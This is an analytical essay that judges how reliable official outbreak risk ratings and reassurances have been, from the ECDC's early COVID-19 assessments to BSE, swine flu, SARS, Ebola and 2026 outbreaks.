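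Economic forecasts provide a large sample, which outbreak ratings do not. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The consensus of private forecasters had predicted five of 153 recessions by April of the preceding year. Official forecasts were virtually identical to private ones, so they were just as bad at predicting recessions. Forecasters tended to notice that a recession year would be worse than usual, but they badly underestimated how much worse until the year was nearly over.

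Sixty-three countries over 23 years make at most 1,449 country-years, so recessions occurred in about a tenth of them. Someone who predicted growth everywhere, every year, would have been right almost nine times in ten while missing all 153 recessions. (The figure of 5 in 153 is itself only half a score, because it leaves out how often forecasters predicted recessions that never came.)

Some CDC forecasts could earn it credit, because its scenario assessments divide the possible outcomes by number of cases. In *Scenario assessment* (2025), dated 24 October, the CDC judged with moderate confidence that the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would most likely stay below 100 cases. There had been 64 by then, and the outbreak ended on 1 December. The forecast was correct but not difficult. Health authorities wait 42 days after the last patient recovers or dies before declaring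 an Ebola outbreak over, so the last patient must have done so by about 20 October, before the forecast.

The agency's forecast for Marburg in Ethiopia was somewhat harder. On 22 December 2025, with 14 confirmed cases, the CDC's *Scenario assessment* put the most likely total below 30, with low confidence. More than half of known Marburg outbreaks had stayed below that number, and only two new cases had appeared since the start of December. The CDC also ran a branching-process model of the kind described earlier, which gave 14 to 22 true infections if surveillance was highly effective and 17 to 50 if it was less effective. The upper end of the second range fell in the next scenario, which the CDC no longer thought likely by 23 January.

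However, the CDC first published the forecast on that same date, 23 January. It said it did so to show how such assessments work, and there is no sign that it hid any bad forecasts. But an agency that publishes forecasts after the fact can choose which ones to publish, so they should count for much less than forecasts published when they are made.

Scoring official ratings properly would require every rating, including those that turned out badly. The CDC's list includes evaluations of its last three seasonal outlooks for respiratory disease, but no evaluations of its outbreak ratings. Weets and colleagues describe how WHO's outbreak reports now have a standard section for risk assessment, but neither they nor Carlson and colleagues recorded the ratings in their databases, so nobody could use those databases to calculate WHO's hit rate, let alone its discrimination.

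### Why case studies are full of failures

Judging assurances by famous disasters makes them look less reliable than they are. Researchers call this selection on outcome, because the cases are chosen for how they ended. Suppose officials give 1,000 assurances and 20 fail. Journalists and inquiries examine all 20 failures but only 10 of the 980 assurances that held. Someone who reads all 30 studies will see a failure rate of two-thirds, when the true rate is one in 50.

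Studying only failures also distorts the search for warning signs. Suppose officials had said there was "no evidence" of wider spread in 18 of the 20 failures (90%) and 900 of the 980 successes (about 92%). The phrase would have been slightly more common when things went well, but someone who looked only at the failures couldn't know that and might treat it as a red flag.

The remedy is to choose the assurances before looking at what happened, for example by taking everything an agency published in a given period. The CDC table nearly does this, although the CDC chose which outbreaks to assess. In CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), an official explained that the agency had released its June assessment because of public concern, not because the risk was high. The table may therefore omit outbreaks that nobody was worried about, including dangerous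 ones that nobody had noticed.

### Two systems that researchers tested

Italy's health authorities issued risk ratings that varied enough to be worth testing. *COVID-19 response* (Riccardo, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) describes 71 weekly assessments between May 2020 and September 2021, each covering 21 regions and autonomous provinces, for a total of 1,491 ratings. The team adapted a method from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) to rate the probability of uncontrolled transmission and the likely impact on hospitals. They used indicators with fixed thresholds, such as a reproduction number (R) above 1 or COVID-19 patients in more than 30 percent of intensive-care beds. Several warning signs in testing or contact tracing automatically raised the result by one level.

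The ratings were also clearly defined: they were supposed to signal where severe and fatal infections would rise within three weeks if the authorities took no further measures. Riccardo and colleagues judged them accurate, which is encouraging, but they had helped run the system, and their article supports that judgment with graphs rather than counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

The ratings' accuracy would have been hard to score anyway. From November 2020 to May 2021, the ratings helped determine each region's legal restrictions, which could prevent the harm that a high rating predicted. A similar problem arose on a small scale in summer 2020, when some regions went from low to moderate risk and back as health workers contained local clusters. Some experts took these changes for false alarms and began to distrust the method.

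The test of EpiRisk, a scoring tool for new outbreaks, is more transparent. *A rapid risk analysis tool to prioritise response to infectious disease outbreaks* (Lesmanawati, Veenstra and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool gives an outbreak one to three points on each of 14 factors. Seven describe the disease, such as its R0 and whether a vaccine exists, and seven describe the country, such as its income and number of doctors. The paper compares the scores of 61 outbreaks from 2002 to 2018 with the number of deaths.

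| EpiRisk score | Outbreaks | Among the 16 deadliest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Second quarter | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Third quarter | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Highest quarter | 16 | 4 | 25% |

EpiRisk scores distinguished the deadliest outbreaks from the rest somewhat better than chance. Twelve of the 16 deadliest scored in the top half, compared with about eight expected by chance. But only four scored in the top quarter, the same number expected by chance. A health ministry that could afford to respond to only a quarter of the outbreaks would therefore have done no better using EpiRisk than choosing at random.

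The tool gave similar scores to outbreaks with very different death tolls because it adds up the factors with equal weight. Ebola in Sierra Leone, which killed 3,953 people by the study's count, scored 33 points. Diphtheria in Bangladesh, which killed 15, scored 34, and Ebola in the United States, which killed one, scored 29.

The test was also easier than the task officials face. Half of the 61 outbreaks had at least 804 cases, so the sample was largely outbreaks that had already grown. And the tool works only for known pathogens, because users have to enter the R0, the fatality rate and the mode of transmission.

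## COVID-19: ten weeks of low ratings

Scoring tools such as EpiRisk need a known pathogen, and in January 2020 officials were dealing with an unknown one. China told WHO about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. For most of the ten weeks in between, health agencies in Europe and the United States told the public that the risk was low. These were probably the most harmful false reassurances of modern times. The agencies wrote down many of their reasons, so we can identify where their reasoning went wrong.

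### January: "no clear indication"

On 9 January, the ECDC, which assesses disease threats for the European Union, published its first brief, *Pneumonia cases possibly associated with a novel coronavirus in Wuhan, China* (2020). It rated the likelihood of the virus reaching the EU as low, because there was no indication of human-to-human transmission and no case outside China. *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that five briefings from Wuhan's health commission before 11 January also said that there was no evidence of such transmission and that no medical worker had caught the disease. Researchers later concluded that close contacts had been infecting each other since mid-December.

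The ECDC put its emergency plan on alert on 9 January, then returned it to the lowest phase, monitoring, on 14 January. *The EU's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (European Court of Auditors, 2024) links the downgrade to an assessment that found "no clear indication of sustained human-to-human transmission", although the ECDC dates that assessment to 17 January. WHO posted a similar message on Twitter on 14 January, citing preliminary Chinese investigations. The same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited spread within families was possible.

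By 17 January there was evidence of that. ECDC (2020) mentioned two family clusters in Wuhan and a traveller to Japan who had been in contact with someone with a respiratory illness. A version for member states, *Cluster of pneumonia cases caused by a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China* (ECDC, 2020), added that the agency could not exclude low-level circulation in the city. "No clear indication of sustained transmission" was still literally true because of the words "clear" and "sustained", but it was a poor reason to relax.

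The weight that a finding of no evidence deserves depends a lot on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is an even chance that a new virus spreads between people. If investigators would find clear proof of actual spread 95 percent of the time, finding none lowers the probability of spread to about 5 percent. If they would find proof only 20 percent of the time, finding none lowers it only to about 44 percent.

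The search in early January was probably closer to the second kind. The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, describes it in *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/3/2020/TE on how the ECDC gathered and communicated*. The ECDC had no staff in China. It asked its Chinese counterpart about transmission on 10 January, but the number of infected health workers, often the first clear sign of spread between people, came only after intense media reporting. On 27 January the ECDC still lacked a detailed description of the cases and was relying on press reports.

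Modellers using public information did better. On 17 January Natsuko Imai, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published an estimate of the number of cases in Wuhan, based on the three cases then known outside China. About 3,300 international passengers a day left Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people, so roughly 1 person in 576 flew abroad in any ten-day window. The team assumed that about ten days passed between infection and detection. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in Wuhan, with a 95 percent interval of 427 to 4,471.

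Even the bottom of the interval was ten times the official count of 41, and the team warned against ruling out self-sustaining human transmission. The ECDC's summary of the same date includes both the 41 cases and the three exported ones, so the agency lacked only the airline figures and the calculation needed to make the same estimate. China confirmed human-to-human transmission three days later.

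### Why the virus looked routine

In its first update, on 16 January, Sweden's Public Health Agency rated the risk of the disease spreading from China to Sweden as very low. A senior officer later explained to Olofsson (2025, *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*) that the first reports weren't especially worrying because rare viruses turn up in China every year, "sometimes several times a year". Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese authorities had suppressed an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Inner Mongolia only two months before.

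This base-rate argument was a good one on the first day, because by the rough estimate given earlier, between 0.2 and 1.2 percent of the outbreaks that WHO reports become pandemics. But it should have carried less weight as the outbreak stopped resembling routine ones, as it had when the virus turned up in travellers to Thailand and Japan within three weeks of the first report.

When scientists identified the virus as a coronavirus, Swedish experts narrowed their comparison to SARS and MERS, two other coronaviruses. Both had caused limited outbreaks, so Tegnell expected the new virus to take the same course. Two outbreaks are very little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After two contained outbreaks and no escapes, this gives a 1 in 4 chance that the third escapes.

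The comparison also skipped the reason SARS was containable, which was that its patients became most infectious several days after falling ill. In January nobody knew whether this was true of the new virus. One virologist told Olofsson that the comparison began to look wrong when reports showed the disease spreading across Wuhan and not just inside its hospitals. That is a sensible way to use an analogy, because the virologist had a specific expectation that the news could contradict. (Olofsson interviewed only five people, in 2021, and their memories may be tidier than their thinking was.)

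WHO also drew on SARS and MERS, but its rating was much higher. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction* (Peltonen, 2022) recounts that on 23 January WHO's director-general described the risk as very high in China and high both regionally and globally. He did not declare an international emergency until 30 January, and on 15 February he said it was impossible to predict which way the epidemic would go.

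Peltonen argues that WHO was waiting for enough observations to revise its view of coronaviruses, when it should have had the hypothesis of a pandemic ready and acted on the first signs that fitted it. The Swedish officer's point is a problem for this argument. If worrying viruses appear several times a year, closing borders at the first clinical report would produce many false alarms, and governments would soon stop listening. Peltonen's argument works better for cheap precautions, such as testing pneumonia patients who haven't travelled.

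### Three ratings for the same people

By February, official bodies were giving very different ratings to overlapping populations.

| Date in 2020 | ECDC, for the EU and UK public | UK chief medical officers, for the UK | WHO, for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 January | Low likelihood that a detected case would infect others | Low (previously very low) | High |
| 14 February | Low | Moderate, since 30 January | High |
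| 2 March | Moderate to high | Moderate | Very high, since 28 February |
| 12 March | Severe disease: moderate; high for older and chronically ill people | High | Very high |

On 14 February a Londoner was at low risk according to the ECDC and at moderate risk according to the UK's chief medical officers. The ratings did not really conflict, because the ECDC was describing the present and the chief medical officers were advising planners about the future. When the chief medical officers raised their rating on 30 January, they explained that they did not think the risk to individuals had changed, but that government should plan for a wider outbreak. Few members of the public could have worked out this difference from the words "low" and "moderate".

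### The rating of 14 February

In late January ECDC had described its main uncertainty well. On 22 January it called further global spread likely, but thought proper infection control would make secondary cases in the EU unlikely. Four days later, ECDC's *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China* (2020) added that if a country detected an imported case late and had no proper controls, the risk of spread in the community would be "very high". By the end of the month, ECDC's *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020) was reporting the first local transmission in the EU.

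Containment therefore depended on finding cases early, and the agency was confident about this. According to the European Ombudsman, it said on 25 January that European countries had "the necessary capacities to prevent and control an outbreak" once they detected cases. On 13 February it told EU health ministers that laboratories could handle around 8,000 tests a week, which it called substantial. That was about one test a week for every 65,000 people in a population of more than 500 million.

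The next day, the ECDC's *Outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* (2020) rated the risk to the public "currently low". The EU and UK had reported 44 cases, 21 of them infected locally. The ECDC reasoned that since all 44 had links to known clusters, ongoing transmission in the community was "very unlikely".

This reasoning is circular, because people were tested largely on the basis of a link to a known outbreak. Such testing will find mostly linked cases, whether or not the virus is spreading elsewhere. Olofsson describes how health workers in Sweden at first concentrated their limited tests on travellers from affected places. WHO did not extend its definition of a suspected case to all patients with severe, unexplained respiratory infections, whatever their travel history, until 27 February.

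In the same assessment, the ECDC warned that mild cases might easily go undetected in the influenza season, and that some countries already had local transmission with no known link to China. It also acknowledged "considerable uncertainties", yet rated the probability of transmission in Europe no higher than "very low".

A rough calculation suggests that the search had missed most infections. Italy had recorded 35 deaths by 2 March. If about 1 percent of infected people die, typically some three weeks after infection, around 3,500 people in Italy had caught the virus by about 10 February. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but it was far above the 44 confirmed cases in the EU and UK combined.

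The low rating was still a fair description of a person's chance of catching the virus that day, since even 3,500 infections among more than 500 million people is about 1 in 150,000. But the supporting claim, that the virus was not spreading in the community, was false. Governments needed correct information on that point to decide how urgently to prepare.

The ECDC also made a forecast that failed outright. It judged widespread transmission unlikely during the peak of the influenza season, which it expected to last several more weeks. One reason was the small number of reported cases. But it also estimated that each case would infect two to three other people on average (R0) without control measures. At a rate of 2.5, with six days between one infection and the next, 44 cases would grow to about 3,200 in four weeks if nothing slowed the spread. A low starting count was therefore little reassurance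 unless health workers were finding nearly every case. By 2 March, 2,199 cases had been reported.

### The warnings of late February and March

In the United States, the CDC described the risk to the public as low throughout January and February. If anything, it knew less than European authorities about how far the virus had spread, because a fault in its first test kits left most state laboratories unable to test for much of February.

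On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that the virus could soon start spreading in American communities and that disruption to daily life could be "severe". President Trump said the next day that he did not think an outbreak was inevitable (Yeager, *Government's Mixed Messages on Coronavirus Are Dangerous*). The CDC had not raised its rating of the current risk, but Messonnier was making a prediction, which she based on community spread in other countries instead of the low American case count. The spread abroad was much better evidence because the United States had hardly tested anyone.

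The ECDC changed its rating on 2 March, nine days after Italy had reported clusters in Lombardy. Its *Outbreak of novel coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) rated the risk to people in the EU and UK as moderate to high and, usefully, included separate questions about the coming weeks. The auditors write that the agency still considered the risk low to moderate at the start of March, but that can be true of 1 March at most. The new assessment applied "low to moderate" only to areas that had few or no local infections and were testing enough. Without enough testing, those areas were also rated moderate to high.

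The assessment of 2 March still reported "no strong evidence" that people passed on the virus before they had symptoms, but it also reported that 51 percent of confirmed cases in a cruise-ship outbreak had no symptoms when they tested positive. This was a reason to doubt that isolating the sick would be enough, although it didn't prove that the people without symptoms were infectious. Later estimates supported that doubt.

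Ten days later, and three days after Italy had announced a national lockdown, the ECDC called for "immediate targeted action". ECDC's *Novel coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic* (2020) rated the risk of overwhelmed health systems as high but the risk to the general population as moderate, a lower rating than on 2 March, although Europe's position had become much worse. The agency was now rating the risk of severe disease, so anyone who compared only the labels would have thought the danger was receding.

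### What the inquiries found

Four official inquiries have examined parts of this record, and they criticize the ratings less than how governments used the time. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the ECDC underestimated the situation "for a few weeks", then responded quickly, and generally managed well within its powers. The auditors added that most national disease agencies, including the American one, made the same mistake. This makes the ECDC look less incompetent, but it also shows that agreement between the agencies was weak evidence, because they were largely relying on the same Chinese reports and experience of SARS.

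The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found no maladministration at the ECDC (*Ombudsman calls on ECDC to be more open about its work*, 2021). She said the agency's positive assessments of national capacity "quickly became outdated" and blamed much of the problem on its lack of power to collect its own data. She expressly declined to judge whether the science was right, so her decision does not vindicate the ratings.

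The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, went further in its 2021 report. It concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency at its committee's first meeting, on 22 January, and could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission as a precaution. It also found that many governments waited through February to see what would happen, even after WHO had declared an emergency.

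The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar view of Britain in its Module 2 report, published in November 2025. It found that the seriousness of the threat should have been clear by the end of January, and called February a lost month. It cited a modelled estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, though any such estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a lockdown.

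The British case suggests that better ratings might not have been enough. The chief medical officers raised the risk level to moderate on 30 January, expressly so that government would plan, but the lost month came afterwards. The inquiry partly blamed misleading assurances that the country was well prepared for a pandemic. Ministers who believed these capability claims had less reason to act on a higher risk rating.

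### Was it the best evidence available?

In its reply to the auditors, ECDC (2024) defended its ratings by saying that it had continually updated its assessments as information arrived, and pointed to the higher rating of 2 March. In a fuller answer to the European Ombudsman, it said that no country could have tested everyone with symptoms and that it could not have predicted that the virus was already circulating in several countries. It also said that it had done no modelling because there were no data to model and no clear parameters to use.

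This is mostly convincing for the first half of January, when the ECDC asked the right questions and did not get the answers. Its own member countries were not much more forthcoming. As late as 13 March, they had reported only 6,199 cases through the agency's reporting system, while ECDC staff had counted 28,358 by checking official websites.

The defence is much weaker for mid-February, because parameters existed by then. The assessment of 14 February gives an R0 of 2 to 3 and an incubation period of five to six days. Hellewell and colleagues used similar figures in the contact-tracing simulations they published only two weeks later. A month before the assessment, Imperial had already produced a useful estimate from three cases and flight data.

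The agency needed only to allow for undetected spread, not predict it, and it had done so on 26 January when it warned about late detection. No country could test everyone, but testing a sample would have helped. Sweden later estimated how common the virus was in Stockholm by testing 707 people, of whom 18 were positive. European laboratories had capacity for 8,000 tests a week and could have used several hundred on patients with severe pneumonia and no link to China. They might still have missed the outbreak in Lombardy, but "no cases without a link" would then have been evidence about how far the virus had spread, rather than just a result of the rules for testing.

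The ECDC correctly said its data were poor, but it should not have treated them as grounds for confidence. On 14 February the evidence showed only that Europe had found 44 cases and had barely looked for others. "Very unlikely" was too reassuring when the agency wrote it, and would have been even if Lombardy had turned out to be free of the virus.

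## Other outbreaks: assurances that held and assurances that failed

In February 2020 European agencies called community spread very unlikely when they had barely looked for it. Other outbreaks can show whether assurances usually fail this way. In the cases below, some officials promised safety and were wrong, others promised containment and achieved it, and one government warned of an epidemic that never came. Because the cases were chosen for their outcomes, they can't show how often assurances fail, but readers can compare what the officials knew.

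### British beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. The government asked a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether people could catch it. In February 1989 the working party reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It reasoned mainly by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for about two centuries with no sign that people caught it. The working party added that the consequences would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong.

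Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, which suggested that the infection could cross between species. The chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, responded that beef "can be eaten safely by everyone", and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. The variant has since killed 178 people in Britain.

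A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because officials believed the risk was remote. It also rejected the suspicion that the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both farming and food safety, had favoured farmers over consumers. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that officials had for years cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were established science.

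The inquiry also found that the campaign had undermined the main protection, the government's November 1989 ban on the most infectious cattle organs in human food. The safety of beef depended on slaughterhouses removing these organs properly, but nobody had clearly told the workers and inspectors that human lives might be at stake. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found many slaughterhouses breaking the rules, and some had left pieces of spinal cord in carcasses.

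The lack of human cases in 1990 was almost worthless as evidence that beef was safe, because the human disease probably takes ten years or more to appear. People infected in the mid-1980s would still have been healthy.

Even so, 178 deaths over three decades in a population of about 57 million is roughly 1 in 320,000. Acheson's word "safely" was too reassuring. His statement would have held up well if he had said that each person's risk was probably very small but that nobody could yet rule out a disaster.

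### The swine flu that never came

An American army recruit died in February 1976 at Fort Dix, New Jersey, from a type of influenza that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested about 230 soldiers had caught it. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

The virus never spread beyond the base. Vaccination nevertheless began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. The government suspended it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total.

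Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg examined the decision for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised experts for being too confident in theories built on thin evidence, and found that nobody had pressed those experts for a probability. They also argued that the government had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, when production had to start in spring but injections could wait. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, suggested stockpiling the swine flu vaccine until the virus reappeared. By October, officials had gone more than half a year without finding an outbreak anywhere else.

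Raising an alarm that proves false can still be reasonable. Even a 2 percent chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 would have justified the $135 million that Congress provided. The injections are much harder to defend, because by the time they began, the absence of outbreaks was good evidence against a pandemic. Epidemiologists estimated in 2007 that each infected soldier had infected about 1.2 others in the crowded barracks, so in ordinary life each case would probably have led to fewer than one other on average. Nobody had made this estimate in 1976, but officials also didn't revise their view of what the virus might do as the expected outbreaks failed to appear.

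### Two assurances about SARS

On 3 April 2003 China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that SARS was under effective control, that China was safe to visit, and that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, wrote to Chinese broadcasters that one army hospital alone had 60 SARS patients. *Time* magazine published his claim on 8 April.

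Beijing's military hospitals did not report to the city's health authorities, and officials kept WHO's experts out of them until mid-April. *Time* later reported that staff at another hospital had driven patients around in ambulances while the experts visited. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the mayor. The city eventually had about 2,500 cases.

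Southwood's group was wrong about something nobody could yet know, whereas Beijing's figure contradicted what doctors in the city already knew. Outsiders couldn't count the patients themselves, but they had reason to be suspicious because officials in Guangdong province had concealed the start of the same epidemic that winter.

Beijing then quarantined some 30,000 people and built a hospital in about a week. These measures worked largely because SARS patients were most infectious several days after falling ill. On 5 July, WHO announced that the world had contained the disease, 20 days after health workers in Taiwan isolated the last known patient. That was twice the usual maximum incubation period. About 8,100 people had caught SARS and 774 had died.

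That assurance held. A few people later caught the virus in laboratories or, probably, from animals, and one laboratory accident in Beijing led to nine cases in 2004, but no large outbreak followed. WHO had an easier task than Zhang because it waited until it could describe what had already happened. A statement that careful comes too late to help anybody decide what to do during the outbreak.

### Ebola in Guinea and in Dallas

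In 2014 officials gave one assurance about Ebola that failed badly and another that held. Guinea reported an outbreak in late March. On 31 March Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which was treating many of the patients, called it unprecedented because cases were scattered across distant places, including the capital. The next day WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl said the outbreak was still "relatively small".

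Hartl was right about the number of cases. Guinea had reported about 120 suspected cases, while the largest earlier Ebola outbreak, in Uganda in 2000–01, had reached 425. But he was describing the present risk, and MSF was warning about the future because of where the cases were. Responders had ended earlier outbreaks by tracing contacts around a few towns or villages, and they now needed a team in every affected place at once.

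Reported cases fell in late April and May, which seemed to confirm the calmer view, but families were hiding patients and infected people were crossing into Sierra Leone and Liberia. On 21 June, MSF described the epidemic as out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, a delay that an independent panel under Barbara Stocking later called unjustifiable. The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000.

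On 30 September 2014 doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had flown in from Liberia. The CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said he had no doubt that the United States would stop the virus from spreading widely, and it did. None of the family members who had shared a small apartment with Duncan before he went into hospital developed the disease, according to *People with Ebola pose little risk to public in US, experts say*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

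Frieden had also said that practically any American hospital able to isolate a patient could care for one with Ebola. Two of Duncan's nurses then caught the virus, and one took a commercial flight with a slight fever after checking with the CDC. The claim about hospitals failed, but the prediction still held. Ebola passes mainly to people who care for very sick patients, so a hospital's mistakes could infect nurses but were unlikely to start an epidemic in Texas.

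### The Hondius: contained, with room to spare

Officials had a similar margin with Andes virus in May 2026, when they called the risk to the public low or extremely low. ECDC's emergency lead, Gianfranco Spiteri, said authorities understood the virus and had effective measures against it (Outlook Traveller, *Hantavirus Cruise Ship MV Hondius Leaves Tenerife After WHO-Led Global Repatriation Operation*).

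The final count was 13 cases (12 confirmed and one probable) and three deaths. All 13 patients had travelled on the ship. WHO reported that 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine and monitoring and about 336 low-risk contacts had finished monitoring themselves by 2 July. It concluded that the outbreak no longer posed a public health risk. The CDC had already closed its response on 24 June, according to AJMC's *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (2026).

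The ship made the work much easier, because officials had a list of almost everyone at risk. It had left Argentina on 1 April with 121 passengers and 61 crew, according to CIDRAP's *International public health response helped contain Andes hantavirus outbreak*. ECDC advised countries to treat everyone on board as a high-risk contact and to quarantine them for six weeks. Routine screening caught two infections before symptoms developed.

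The response was probably only part of the reason no further cases appeared, although WHO regards their absence as proof that the response interrupted transmission. Thirty-two passengers left the ship at Saint Helena between 22 and 24 April, more than a week before WHO heard of the outbreak. Other people shared flights with patients or looked after them before anyone suspected Andes virus. None of the contacts off the ship became infected, even those who had taken no precautions. This fits the lower estimates of how easily the virus spreads outside crowded gatherings, and suggests that the assurance might well have held even if the response had been sloppier.

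### What officials said about Ebola in Congo

The Congolese government declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer type of Ebola, on 15 May. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic was larger. In May, officials mostly did not promise quick containment.

On the day of the declaration, Africa CDC (2026), the African Union's health agency, listed reasons to worry, including fighting, movement between mining areas and gaps in the lists of patients' contacts. Its director, Jean Kaseya, promised only to "help contain transmission as quickly as possible". According to News On AIR's *Congo warns newly declared Ebola outbreak in Ituri involves Bundibugyo strain* (2026), Congo's health minister, Roger Kamba, warned that there was no vaccine or specific treatment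 for the virus, which could kill up to half of patients. On 26 May Kamba said the country was "still at the beginning of an epidemic", according to China Daily's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak still at early stage but cases rising* (2026).

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, came closest to promising containment. In a speech on 25 May, he told ministers that "we will stop this one too", but also said that the epidemic was outpacing the responders and would get worse before it got better (WHO, 2026). Five days later, at a press conference in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, he said that Congo had ended all sixteen of its earlier Ebola outbreaks and that this history gave him "real confidence" (WHO, 2026). He also said that WHO had received only a third of the funding it needed (Africanews, *WHO chief is confident Ebola outbreak in DR Congo can be stopped*, 2026). The government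 and WHO then called Congo's experience a "firm foundation" for control (WHO, *Joint statement by the Government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026).

None of these predictions had a date, so they can't turn out false while the epidemic continues. All sixteen earlier outbreaks ended, which is good evidence that the seventeenth will end, but not that it will be small. The 2018–20 outbreak in the same region counts as one of the successes, and it killed nearly 2,300 people, according to Khaleej Times' *WHO says Ebola risk high regionally, low worldwide* (2026). Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese virologist who helped discover Ebola, told Health Policy Watch that public health measures had controlled Congo's Bundibugyo outbreak in 2012. That was the country's only earlier outbreak of this virus.

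On the day Tedros spoke in Bunia, MSF's *Ituri's overlapping crises leave millions at risk* (2026) reported that no Ebola outbreak had ever recorded so many cases so soon after its declaration. As in 2014, MSF described how the outbreak differed from earlier ones, while WHO's leader described how earlier ones had ended. This time, though, WHO formally rated the risk within Congo very high, in line with MSF's account. It had rated the risk to people on the Hondius only moderate, so in these two outbreaks, at least, its ratings did distinguish a higher risk from a lower one.

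Some officials did mention dates and limits, mostly in the form of plans. Kamba expected the response to last four to six months, so it would have ended by late November. CIDRAP's *WHO, Africa CDC announce joint Ebola response plan* (2026) describes a $518 million plan, also running to November, to "stop the outbreak where it is". Kamba's best case, according to California Insider (2026), was to hold the virus to the three provinces that already had it, but it has since reached eight.

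Kaseya did make one firm promise, though it was about medicines. He said in late May that Africa CDC would "for sure" make certain that there was a vaccine and a medicine against the virus by the end of 2026 (TRT Afrika, *Africa CDC aims for Ebola vaccine by end of 2026*, 2026). By mid-November regulators had approved neither. The first vaccine trial had begun only on 23 October, with initial results due in early 2027 (Xinhua, *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections*, 2026). Unless Kaseya meant only that there would be candidates to test, the promise will almost certainly fail.

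### Why Congo could not contain it and Uganda could

At a briefing on 5 June, the CDC's incident manager for Ebola, Satish Pillai, said, "We know how to end this." According to the CDC transcript, a colleague had warned minutes earlier that without strong measures the outbreak could become as large as West Africa's. Both statements can be true, because health workers can know what to do with a patient and still be unable to reach one.

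Responders started late. The first suspected death dates from 20 April, Khaleej Times reported, but the virus spread unnoticed until 5 May, when a social media post about deaths raised the alarm. Investigators collected samples about a week later, and the first tests could not identify Bundibugyo virus. Conflict then kept responders from reaching many patients. By November WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care, Xinhua reported. After one armed attack in North Kivu province, responders lost touch with more than 1,000 contacts, and three confirmed patients went missing.

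The official follow-up rate makes contact tracing look more effective than it is. Health workers have recently been following up 79 to 84 percent of listed contacts each week, below the target of 95 percent. But only 15 percent of new cases come from known contacts, according to The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*, so most chains of infection are going untracked. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occur outside treatment centres, according to a joint statement by UN agencies and their partners carried by allAfrica (2026).

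According to the same statement, responders have controlled most of the early epicentres. Nationally, there were 1,472 new cases in the three weeks ending 7 November, about 6 percent more than in the previous three weeks. Growth that slow implies an R only slightly above 1 if testing hasn't changed much, but there are still 400 to 500 new cases a week. Kaseya called the outbreak "still not under control" on 15 November, and described coordination between Congo and its donors as "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

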